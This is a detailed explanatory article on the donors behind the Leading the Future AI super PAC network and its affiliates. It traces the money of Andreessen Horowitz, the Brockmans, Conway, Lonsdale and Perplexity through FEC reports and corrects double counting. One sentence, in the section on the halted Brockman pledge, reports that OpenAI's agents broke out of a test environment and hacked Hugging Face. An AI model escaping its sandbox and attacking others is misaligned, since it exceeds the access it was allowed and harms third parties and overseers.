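# Who funds Leading the Future: Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway and other donors

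## The network's committees and where their donors are recorded

Leading the Future (LTF) is an American super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. It leads a network of committees that back candidates who favour light and mainly federal regulation of artificial intelligence. The network went public in late August 2025 with an announced $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its backers at that point as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

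Two political operatives, one from each party, run Leading the Future (LTF). Zac Moffatt is chief executive of Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Since 2023 he has also been a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes LTF as a copy of Fairshake, with the same mix of super PACs and advocacy nonprofits.

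In its launch release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), LTF said its mission was to keep the United States the global leader in AI. More narrowly, it wants members of Congress from both parties who will pass a federal AI policy, so that companies do not face a different law in each state, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025. LTF planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025).

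Most accounts of the donors begin with that $100 million, which is a pity, because nobody outside the network can check it directly. What anyone can check is the money that the committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that receives and publishes their accounts. The work goes in this order:

1. Identify the committees.
2. Open each periodic report.
3. Read the itemised receipts.
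4. Remove transfers between the network's own committees.
5. Compare what remains with what the donors pledged.

### What the law makes public

A committee becomes a super PAC by telling the FEC that it intends to be one. In the standard letter, *Form 1, Statement of Organization*, the treasurer cites the appeals court decision SpeechNow v. FEC and states that the committee will raise unlimited funds for independent expenditures, which are ads and other messages for or against a candidate made without coordinating with any campaign. The treasurer also promises that none of the money will go to federal candidates.

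A super PAC can accept unlimited contributions, but it must regularly report its receipts and disbursements. Its reports list donors with the date and amount of each gift and, for individuals, an employer and occupation. They must also give the name and address of everyone to whom it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group filed with the FEC in May, alleges that two of the network's super PACs broke the spending rule by routing over nine-tenths of their payments through two newly formed companies. The complaint does not challenge their donor lists.

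Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4), a type of advocacy nonprofit that is named after a section of the tax code and need not publish its donors. Critics call such groups "dark money" when they spend on elections, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also uses the term. When Build American AI launched in October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot of LTF that would run ads about legislation while LTF concentrated on the midterm races. The $500,000 that LTF gave it on 9 October 2025 is public because LTF has to report its spending. Donations from anyone else are not public unless the donor discloses them.

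### The committees

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political money, lists four committees and one nonprofit in the network. *Race for the Future*, a page in the AI publication Transformer's campaign finance tracker, adds a fifth super PAC. Campaign Legal Center found one more committee, a Florida state committee whose only contributor was Leading the Future.

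| Body | Role | FEC number | Where its donors appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lead super PAC; collects the largest gifts and funds the others | C00916114 | FEC |
| Think Big | Super PAC for Democratic candidates | C00923417 | FEC |
| American Mission | Super PAC for Republican candidates | C00916692 | FEC |
| Building the Future | Super PAC for candidates who favour data centres | C00960328 | FEC |
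| Race for the Future | Super PAC with no money reported up to 31 March 2026 | C00909911 | FEC |
| American Mission Florida | State committee; supported Byron Donalds for governor | None | Florida Division of Elections |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) for issue campaigns | None | No public record |

LTF registered on 15 August 2025, ten days before the first news of the launch. American Mission followed on 20 August and Think Big on 15 October. Building the Future came late in the 2026 campaign and began running ads only in mid-October. Race for the Future appears to be older than LTF, because its FEC number is lower and the numbers in this group rise with the date of registration, but it is empty and so has no bearing on who paid.

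As of late April 2026, LTF had reported no independent expenditures. It passed money to American Mission and Think Big, which bought the ads. Separate committees let the same donors appeal to each party's voters in that party's own terms. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, compares a Think Big ad that praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA" with a Texas ad that promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

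Citation Needed argues that these layers obscure where the money came from. That is plainly right for the nonprofit but seems overstated for the super PACs. A viewer who looks up Think Big will find LTF as its main donor, and one more search will turn up LTF's own donors. The extra step takes some time, and the layers can lead to double counting.

### The reports and their dates

In 2025, a non-election year, committees on the ordinary schedule filed twice, according to the FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)*. In 2026 they could file quarterly or monthly. The dates below are for quarterly filers and come from the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* and *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*.

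| Report | Period it covers | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year 2025 | To 30 June 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| Year-end 2025 | To 31 December 2025 | 31 January 2026 |
| April quarterly | 1 January to 31 March 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| July quarterly | 1 April to 30 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| October quarterly | 1 July to 30 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Pre-general | 1 to 14 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 |
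| Post-general | 15 October to 23 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Year-end 2026 | 24 November to 31 December 2026 | 31 January 2027 |

A committee that files quarterly must file the pre-general report only if it made contributions or expenditures for the general election during the two weeks the report covers and had not already reported them. If it doesn't file that report, its next one covers activity from 1 October. Every committee must file the post-general report.

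Leading the Future has filed quarterly, while Think Big and American Mission filed monthly in 2026. Monthly reports are due on the 20th of each month from February to October, and pre- and post-general election reports replace the November and December ones. So the committees' figures often end on different dates. If Leading the Future paid Think Big in July, for example, Think Big would report the money on 20 August and Leading the Future not until 15 October.

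LTF was formed after the mid-year reporting deadline in 2025, so its first report was the year-end one, which it filed on 30 January 2026. For the five months before that, the public had the announcement but no report to check it against. A similar gap opened around the election on 3 November 2026. Money received after 14 October did not have to appear in a periodic report until a month after the vote. Committees must report many independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, but they disclose the donors later. By 1 December, Transformer's *Building the Future* listed $2.51 million of independent expenditures by the committee of that name, all in support of one Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina. It listed receipts of $0 because the receipts data ended on 30 September.

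### Reading the receipts

Receipts are all the money a committee reports to the FEC as having come in, including donations and other income such as interest. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists total receipts of $50,310,579.36 for 15 August to 31 December 2025. Donors gave $50,100,000 of this, and the remaining $210,579.36 was bank interest. The committee reported no small, unitemised gifts, so every donation in the report appears with the donor's name.

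Some gifts have more than one entry, so a reader can count the same money twice. The largest entry is $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, dated 22 August 2025. Below it are two entries of $12.5 million each, for Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, marked "partnership attribution". These divide the firm's gift between its founders and add no money to it, so the page totals leave them out.

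In its complaint, Campaign Legal Center almost certainly counts the same $50 million twice. It credits Andreessen and Horowitz with $25 million each and their firm with another $50 million, which together with the remaining donors makes up the "over $125 million" in its opening paragraph. But Transformer's *Leading the Future* puts LTF's total receipts up to 31 March 2026 at $75.54 million.

The news outlet NOTUS wrote in its account of the year-end filings that LTF gave "$5 million each" to two super PACs, then added Build American AI to the same sentence. Readers could easily conclude that Build American AI, a nonprofit, also got $5 million, but LTF reported giving it $500,000.

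### Taking out the transfers

A transfer is money that moves from one committee of the network to another. Near the end of LTF's year-end report is this entry:

| Payer | Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big (C00923417) | 15 December 2025 | $5,000,000 | Contribution expense |

LTF sent American Mission the same amount on the same day. On its FEC form, LTF entered zero on the line for transfers to affiliated committees and reported both payments on the next line, for contributions to other political committees. A search for only the word "transfer" will miss them.

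Think Big reported the $5 million from LTF as a receipt, as required. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) therefore lists $5.5 million in receipts for Think Big in 2025, although only $500,000 of that, from Conway, was new to the network. LTF had already reported the other $5 million when its own donors contributed it, so treating it as a donation to Think Big would count it twice.

Outside donors had paid the three super PACs $50.85 million by 31 December 2025. LTF took in $50.31 million, Think Big $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, for a total of $61.06 million. American Mission's money came from LTF, which gave $5 million, and a Lonsdale company, which gave $250,000. The $50.85 million excludes the two transfers between the committees, which totaled $10 million, and LTF's $0.21 million of interest.

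Trackers do not consistently subtract LTF's transfers to the network's other committees. Citation Needed gives a combined total of $80.8 million for the network, adding $75.1 million for LTF, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. The American Mission figure excludes LTF's money, but the Think Big figure includes $5 million of it, which is therefore counted twice. The potential for double-counting grew during 2026 as LTF sent more money. Transformer's *Think Big* reports that the committee had raised $25.03 million by 14 October 2026, of which $24.5 million came from LTF.

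### Pledges, announced totals and cash on hand

A pledge appears in FEC reports only after the donor pays, so it may never appear. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to make a second $25 million gift.

The network's announced fundraising totals can include money raised by its affiliates, including the nonprofit, and possibly pledges, so they don't correspond to any single figure in the filings. LTF dates only $25.1 million of its receipts to the days before it launched publicly and announced $100 million. The rest may have been pledges or money for other parts of the network. Later announcements also included affiliates. In April 2026, the network claimed more than $140 million for LTF and its affiliates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) presented that figure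 alongside the $25 million that LTF alone had raised in the first quarter.

Cash on hand is the money a committee still holds when a reporting period ends. LTF held $39.27 million at the end of 2025, after disbursing $11.04 million, mostly through the two transfers. In July 2026 it held about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Cash on hand shows how much LTF could still spend but not how much donors gave, since it falls whenever LTF pays a bill or funds an affiliate.

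Anyone matching a pledge or a launch announcement to a payment has to search every committee's reports for both personal and company names. Conway and Lonsdale were both listed as LTF backers in August 2025, but neither is among the donors in LTF's year-end report. Conway's gift is in Think Big's report, and Lonsdale's is in American Mission's, under the name Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc.

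## The investors and companies: Andreessen Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway and Perplexity

Conway and Lonsdale are easy to miss because each gave to an affiliate, but finding them changes the total very little. By the latest receipts that Citation Needed listed in early December 2026, outside donors had put $75.85 million into the network's federal super PACs. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) paid about two-thirds of it. Only six payers appear:

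| Payer | Recipient | Date | Amount received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management, LLC | Leading the Future | 22 August 2025 and 11 February 2026 | $50,000,000 | 65.9% |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | 12 September 2025 | $25,000,000 | 33.0% |
| Ronald Conway | Think Big | 21 October 2025 | $500,000 | 0.7% |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc. | American Mission | By 31 December 2025 | $250,000 | 0.3% |
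| Perplex AI Inc. | Leading the Future | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 | 0.1% |

Andreessen Horowitz has given Leading the Future 500 times as much as Perplexity has, though the launch coverage named these backers side by side as if they were roughly equal partners.

### Andreessen Horowitz's two payments

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave Leading the Future (LTF) $25 million on 22 August 2025, a week after LTF registered and three days before news of the launch. It gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026. LTF's April quarterly report lists no other donor for the first three months of 2026, and the rest of the quarter's income was $225,222.23 in bank interest. By 31 March, LTF had received $75.54 million in total, 66% of it from a16z.

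The firm probably did not give again later in the year. LTF began the second quarter with $51.14 million and sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, which would have left $31.14 million if it had no income or other spending. According to Axios, it ended June with $31.5 million, so it took in about $0.4 million during the quarter plus whatever it spent on running costs, which were only $0.35 million in the first quarter. Another gift on the scale of the first two would have made the June balance much higher.

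Citation Needed's donor list is the best evidence for the months after June. In early December it still showed no a16z donations after 11 February, but it might not yet have included a gift from late October or November, because the post-general report was due on 3 December.

LTF could have paid for everything it did in the first half of 2026 without the $25 million it received in February. It started the year with $39.27 million, disbursed $13.35 million by the end of March and sent $20 million to its affiliates in the second quarter. That would have left almost $6 million of its starting balance for running costs. The $25 million stayed in reserve, but a super PAC can influence a candidate just by holding money that it might spend against them, and a larger balance makes the threat more credible.

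### Who gets the credit, the firm or its founders?

LTF reported the February payment the same way as the first, with one line for the firm and a $12.5 million line for each founder. The founders' lines do not count towards the total.

The extra lines exist because federal rules attribute a limited liability company's political gifts to both the company and its partners if it files its taxes as a partnership. The partners can divide a gift in proportion to their shares of the profits or agree on another split, as long as the gift reduces only the profits of the partners it is attributed to. For gifts to candidates, this stops people from using a firm to get around their personal limits. Gifts to super PACs have no limits, so here the rule only lets the public see which partners the money is attributed to.

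Both of the usual descriptions are partly right. The company sent the money, but the cost should come out of the two founders' profits and not their colleagues'. Reporters and trackers choose different descriptions, so a reader who sees both may mistake them for two sets of gifts.

When LTF launched, Moore named the firm as a donor. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) credited the 2025 money to the founders, at $12.5 million each. After the February gift, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) again credited the two men, while Axios attributed the same $25 million to the firm "and its co-founders". NOTUS named the firm among LTF's main donors and then wrote, in the same article, that Andreessen and Horowitz had each "personally" given $12.5 million.

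Trackers have the same problem. Follow the Crypto, a database of political spending by the crypto industry and its investors, lists the full $50 million on its page for a16z. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* has the same total but classes it as individual donations, with a standard note that such gifts come from employees and "not from the company itself". LTF's own reports list the company as the payer, so the note is wrong for these gifts. Transformer seems to have kept the entries for the founders and dropped those for the firm, which leaves the total correct but attributes the money to the wrong source.

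Keeping all three lines is a much bigger mistake. The table below shows how adding up every entry affects the total for LTF's receipts up to 31 March 2026.

| Entry | Correct count | Adding every line |
|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $50.00 million | $50.00 million |
| Marc Andreessen | Included above | $25.00 million |
| Benjamin Horowitz | Included above | $25.00 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25.00 million | $25.00 million |
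| Perplex AI Inc. | $0.10 million | $0.10 million |
| **All donations** | **$75.10 million** | **$125.10 million** |
| Bank interest | $0.44 million | $0.44 million |
| **Total receipts** | **$75.54 million** | **$125.54 million** |

The inflated donations figure, $125.1 million, is the sum of the donor amounts in Campaign Legal Center's complaint. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes LTF and is backed by tech workers, states on its website that LTF has raised $125.5 million, which matches the inflated receipts figure to the first decimal place. It does not explain how it calculated the total, but the match makes double counting by far the most likely explanation.

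In January 2026 LTF announced that its network, including affiliates and nonprofit groups, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. A total that counts a16z twice matches this figure almost exactly, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things over different periods.

The safest wording is that a16z paid LTF $50 million and attributed half to each founder.

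### The Fairshake precedent

The firm had earlier funded a similar effort for crypto, giving $44 million to Fairshake by July 2024 under the name AH Capital Management, according to Fortune (2024). The same company funds LTF as A16Z Capital Management LLC, which Congress.wiki, a database of lobbying disclosures, lists as formerly AH Capital Management and as doing business as Andreessen Horowitz. Anyone comparing the firm's giving across the two elections has to search for both names.

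For 2024, Fortune used figures from the research group OpenSecrets to report that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given more than $24 million, either individually or through the firm. Each man's half of the Fairshake money is $22 million, so it must account for most of his total.

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Name of payer | AH Capital Management | A16Z Capital Management, LLC |
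| Amount | $44 million | $50 million |
| Counted up to | July 2024 | 31 March 2026 |

The firm paid LTF its $50 million in under six months. That is more money, given faster, than it had reportedly put into Fairshake by the summer before the 2024 election.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the Fairshake method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules and rewarding allies in both parties. Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, calls groups that copy this method "corporate supremacist" super PACs. LTF copied it closely and used the same strategist. Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote an AI safety law, and Bores lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress.

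The method may not suit AI as well as it suited crypto. Sledge found that by late October 2026 only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs, including those that want stricter rules, had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. That seems right. Candidates risked little by taking Fairshake's help because few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation, but opponents can use the AI industry's support against a candidate in ads.

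### The firm's argument and its critics

Andreessen and Horowitz explained their political giving in a July 2024 essay, *The Little Tech Agenda*. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to the technology giants. They argue that badly designed regulation protects large companies, which can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to deal with it, and crushes small ones that might have competed with them. They promised to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or views on other subjects.

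This is a reasonable argument for a single federal AI law. A start-up with ten employees has to follow the same state statutes as Google, and fifty versions of them would hurt it more than Google. The argument suits LTF less well, because its only other large donors are the president of OpenAI and his wife, and OpenAI is worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center. Sledge describes LTF as paid for by OpenAI's president and investors, which suggests a shared financial interest more than a defence of small companies against big ones.

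Campaign Legal Center says Andreessen and Horowitz belong to a very small group that expects to profit from AI and is spending to decide how government regulates it, as the oil and drug industries did before. On its page *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs*, Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses the donors of "enriching themselves" at the expense of jobs and children's safety.

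The founders have a financial interest, but that does not prove that their stated reasons are insincere. People who invest in start-ups for a living will tend to believe that start-ups are good for the country, and they will also make money if laws help start-ups, so either motive could explain the $50 million. A better test would be how they responded to a bill that helped new AI companies but hurt a16z's largest holdings, because they would then have to choose between the two motives.

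The promise to ignore party is easier to check. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the network. Of that, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.6 million supported Democrats, and $8.2 million opposed Democrats, nearly all of it spent against Bores. None of the money opposed a Republican. The network has helped both parties, but its spending has favored Republicans.

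The firm's other political money also leans Republican. Follow the Crypto's page, which combines gifts by a16z with those of its staff, lists $6 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, and $1.75 million to another that supports Senate Republicans. The Republican Party's Senate committee received $479,534, and the Democratic Party's received $188,600. The list also includes many individual Democrats, as one would expect from a donor who cares mostly about one issue and thinks one party is currently better on it.

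A super PAC is useful to a donor of this size because federal law caps gifts to candidates. According to Transformer, donors connected with a16z gave $10,000 to the campaign of Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, while Think Big, which gets nearly all its money from LTF, spent $374,318 supporting him.

### Perplexity, Conway and Lonsdale

The other three investors and companies gave $850,000 between them, or 1.1% of the outside money. FEC forms do not include donors' reasons for giving, so the choice of committee is the best clue to what each one wanted.

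**Perplexity** gave $100,000 on 22 August 2025, the same day as a16z's first payment. Leading the Future's year-end report lists the donor as "Perplex AI Inc.", with an address in San Francisco, and Transformer repeats that spelling, so a search for "Perplexity" could easily miss the gift. We can still identify the donor because LTF itself named Perplexity as one and Campaign Legal Center matched the company to the same $100,000. This is the only gift in the table from an AI company. It made up 0.13% of LTF's receipts up to 31 March, so the company's prominence in the launch coverage had little to do with its money. Its name let LTF present itself as backed by an AI company as well as by investors and an executive.

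**Ron Conway** founded SV Angel, a firm that invests in young technology companies. He gave Think Big $500,000 on 21 October 2025, six days after the committee registered. NOTUS found the gift in Think Big's year-end filing, and Transformer's table of the committee's donors also lists it.

Conway gave the money himself. Citation Needed lists his donation under "SV Angel" only because it groups donors by employer. By Transformer's figures, LTF and Conway account for all but about $30,000 of Think Big's receipts up to 14 October 2026, so the firm could not have separately given more than that. The remainder could be interest.

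His choice of the Democratic affiliate fits the rest of his giving. Follow the Crypto's *Ron Conway* lists just over $2 million in 2025 to HMP, a super PAC that supports House Democrats, and $578,200 to the party's House campaign committee. A gift to LTF could have paid for Republican ads. Giving to Think Big let Conway support the network's position on AI without helping Republicans, which is probably why his name is missing from LTF's own report. His $500,000 gift was also about a quarter of what he gave HMP that year, so AI policy was not his main political cause.

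**Joe Lonsdale** co-founded Palantir, which builds AI systems for companies and government agencies, and now runs the venture capital firm 8VC. American Mission's year-end report lists $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Inc. Campaign Legal Center's complaint says only that he "appears" to control this company, but the link is strong, because press reports connected the company to him in 2024, when it gave $1 million to America PAC, a super PAC that supported Trump.

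8VC does not appear as a donor. Lonsdale Enterprises was American Mission's only outside donor in 2025, and Citation Needed still showed only $250,000 in outside money for the committee in December 2026. Lonsdale and Conway are on opposite political sides, and each gave to the affiliate that supports his own party's candidates.

No other outside donors appear in the three committees' receipts.

### Is the network "Palantir-backed"?

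Some accounts list Palantir among the network's funders. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online spending tracker, labels the network "OpenAI/a16z/Palantir/Perplexity". Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites a May 2026 Wired article whose web address describes LTF as a super PAC "backed by OpenAI and Palantir".

The filings do not support this. Palantir has given nothing to LTF, Think Big or American Mission in any receipt on record. The label appears to rest on Lonsdale, who gave through a company of his own. His gift was a third of one per cent of the outside money, and it went to an affiliate. Conway gave twice as much, yet nobody calls the network "SV Angel-backed". Palantir is a far more famous and more controversial company, which probably explains the difference. (The "OpenAI" half of the label has a similar weakness, since the money came from the Brockmans and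 not from the company, but at least they gave a third of the total.)

It is accurate to say the network is "backed by a co-founder of Palantir." Almost anyone could have given to Build American AI, the nonprofit that does not publish its donors, so the possibility that Palantir did is no reason to name the company as a backer of the network.

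## Greg and Anna Brockman: $50 million pledged, $25 million paid

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna were supposed to match the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future (LTF). They have paid $25 million, all in September 2025.

*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Stan and Yildirim, 2026) attributes the $50 million figure to LTF, which was expecting the money, and not to the couple.

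| Date | Event | The money |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | LTF says the couple will give $25 million that year and $25 million in 2026 | $50 million pledged |
| 12 September 2025 | LTF receives $12.5 million from each spouse | $25 million received |
| February 2026 | LTF tells The New York Times that the second $25 million will come in the first quarter | $25 million still pledged |
| 31 March 2026 | The first quarter ends with a16z as LTF's only donor | Nothing more received |
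| 11 June 2026 | Brockman tells OpenAI staff that the couple have "no plans to donate more at this time" | Second half on hold |
| 30 June 2026 | The second quarter ends without a gift from the couple | Nothing more received |
| 30 September 2026 | The New York Times reports Brockman's message | Change becomes public |

NOTUS reported that Greg and Anna Brockman each paid $12.5 million in 2025. Unlike the matching entries for Andreessen and Horowitz, these are two separate gifts, so both count towards the total.

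Transformer's donor table lists OpenAI as Greg's employer. Anna's entry has "information requested per best efforts", the standard wording when a committee has asked for a donor's employer and not received an answer. A search for donors employed by OpenAI will therefore find only half of the couple's donations.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future listed no debts owed to it on 31 March, although it had told a newspaper to expect the missing $25 million by that date. Readers could spot the gap only by comparing the February statement with the report, which was filed on 15 April. Brockman never publicly announced the change.

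### Why Brockman gave

Brockman explained his political giving to Wired in February 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, though openly hostile to him, clearly summarizes his reasons. He sees himself as an apolitical technologist who wants AI to benefit everyone, and he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against the technology. Gizmodo also cites a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high.

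The couple had no history of giving on this scale, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In 2025 they also gave $25 million to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans' gift makes more sense as a way to protect the AI industry from a hostile public than as a way to improve the public's view of AI. LTF's affiliates ran ads praising some candidates for fighting MAGA and others for belonging to it, which were unlikely to make anyone feel better about AI. Electing legislators who would resist pressure for strict rules is a normal reason to fund a super PAC, but it is harder to describe as apolitical than improving AI's image.

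### Why the second payment stopped

Brockman told staff in a message that he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction for people there. In the fuller version that Yildirim quotes, he also wrote that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". It is unclear whether "the ship" meant LTF or the reaction to it inside OpenAI.

In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credits OpenAI's staff with changing Brockman's mind. The article, which Semafor published two days after the Times story, draws on internal Slack messages. Its account begins on 1 June, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a public statement that distanced the company from LTF. Brockman's message followed ten days later. The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that opposes LTF, also said that pressure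 from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, though it has an interest in claiming a win.

The other explanation is that Brockman had become unhappy with LTF's choices. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of its spending decisions, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan summarises. He most likely disagreed with the campaign against Alex Bores, because the network spent more on that than on any other attack. The campaign was expensive and also made Bores famous. By Sledge's count, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), LTF's network and Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Bores said afterwards that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

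But Pho and Waldron (2026) write in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that Brockman "really didn't want" Bores to win. Both accounts could be true, since a donor can want a candidate to lose and still think that millions of dollars of attack ads were a mistake.

The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. The second payment was due by 31 March, ten weeks before Brockman wrote to staff, so the dispute in June cannot fully explain why it was late. He may already have had doubts, or he may have been in no hurry because LTF did not yet need the money. But his message to staff is mostly about the effect on them, so pressure from employees probably led to the decision not to pay.

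Much of the wider backlash Yildirim describes came too late to have influenced Brockman in June. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made AI safety a bigger political issue. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staff signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse LTF's money. These events may have made it harder for Brockman to change his mind again, though he had left himself room to do so by saying only that he had no plans to give "at this time."

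### The staff gifts to the Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance launched in mid-June with backing from tech workers and unions. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a $5 million effort to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley. In July, a group of OpenAI employees contributed more than $200,000.

Accounts differ on whether the employees had paid. Yildirim, citing Wired, writes that they "had donated" the money, while Stan, citing Quartz, writes that they said they "would pool" it. The Brockmans' much larger contribution raised the same question of whether money had been pledged or paid. The alliance's FEC reports would show whether it had received the employees' money.

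The alliance launched after Brockman's message, so the gifts cannot have caused him to stop. They are better evidence of how strongly some employees felt, because they came a month after he told staff he had no plans to give more. Those employees evidently did not think his statement settled the matter. LTF still had the first $25 million, and Brockman had not publicly asked for it back or disowned the group.

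According to Pho and Waldron, OpenAI's biggest individual donors also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. They note that this put OpenAI's workers on the same side as Anthropic, a direct competitor whose employees and executives largely agreed with each other. The gifts show that Brockman's donation did not represent everyone who worked for him, though they don't establish what most OpenAI employees thought, because large political donors are not a random sample of a company's staff.

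The Brockmans gave LTF about 125 times as much as the employees put towards the Guardrails Alliance. The employees' influence came from working at OpenAI, where Brockman could not easily ignore them. If they did persuade him to withhold the second $25 million, that affected LTF's budget far more than their own money could have.

### Is LTF "OpenAI-funded"?

OpenAI answered this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the statement Kwon had previewed for staff. The company wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee, and it promised to be transparent if that changed. It said that any involvement by the Brockmans with LTF was "in a personal capacity" and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had visibility into its operations.

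The filings support the main claim in OpenAI's denial, since the company appears in LTF's reports only as Greg Brockman's employer. However, the denial does not mention nonprofits, so it does not rule out a gift to Build American AI.

Critics reply that the president of a company cannot take off the job when he writes a cheque. OpenAI employees told the Journal that they saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. There is a good deal to be said for this:

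- Brockman helped to launch LTF, so OpenAI's claim to have no view into the group is true of the company at most and not of its president.
- OpenAI had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws a few months before he gave, so his money went to a group with much the same aim as the company's lobbying.
- As a co-founder, he stands to gain if the rules favour OpenAI.
- He conceded in his own message that LTF kept reflecting on the company.

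These points show that the gift served OpenAI's interests, or seemed to, but they don't show that OpenAI paid for it. If an employee's donation counted as the employer's, OpenAI would also be funding the other side of the same fight through the Guardrails Alliance. A president does represent a company in a way that an engineer doesn't. That may affect whose views the donation reflects, but it doesn't change whose money it was.

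The two sets of aims have also diverged since the donation. Yildirim reports that by September 2026, OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs. In its June statement, OpenAI wrote that groups working on AI policy should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one). It did not accuse LTF by name, but the remark comes two paragraphs after the one about LTF and reads like a criticism of it.

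Campaign Legal Center says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have together given more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and "dark money" groups. A reader could easily take this to mean that OpenAI gave to LTF. Sledge, as paraphrased by Bot Mutiny, is more careful and attributes much of LTF's funding to an executive at OpenAI or investors in it. Bot Mutiny's headline uses "OpenAI-linked", which is defensible. "Funded by OpenAI's president and his wife" is accurate, but "OpenAI-funded" is wrong for the super PACs.

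### How the pledge became a payment in print

In an August 2026 Fortune story, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million*, Lake (2026) wrote that "earlier this year" the Brockmans had "put $50 million into" LTF. This was background in a story about the couple's $5.5 million gift to help buy land near the nest of Jackie and Shadow, a pair of bald eagles in California with a popular webcam.

The story's figure is double the $25 million the couple had paid, and its year is also wrong. LTF received the money in 2025 and nothing from them in 2026. Its first-quarter report had been public for more than three months when the story appeared. Brockman had also told his staff in June that the couple had given $25 million "so far", but that message was not yet public.

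The Brennan Center correctly wrote that the Brockmans "committed to contributing" $50 million. A later writer who needs one line of background can easily shorten this to "gave" or "put", which misreports the pledge as a payment. The risk is greatest in stories about something else, where writers have little reason to check an FEC report.

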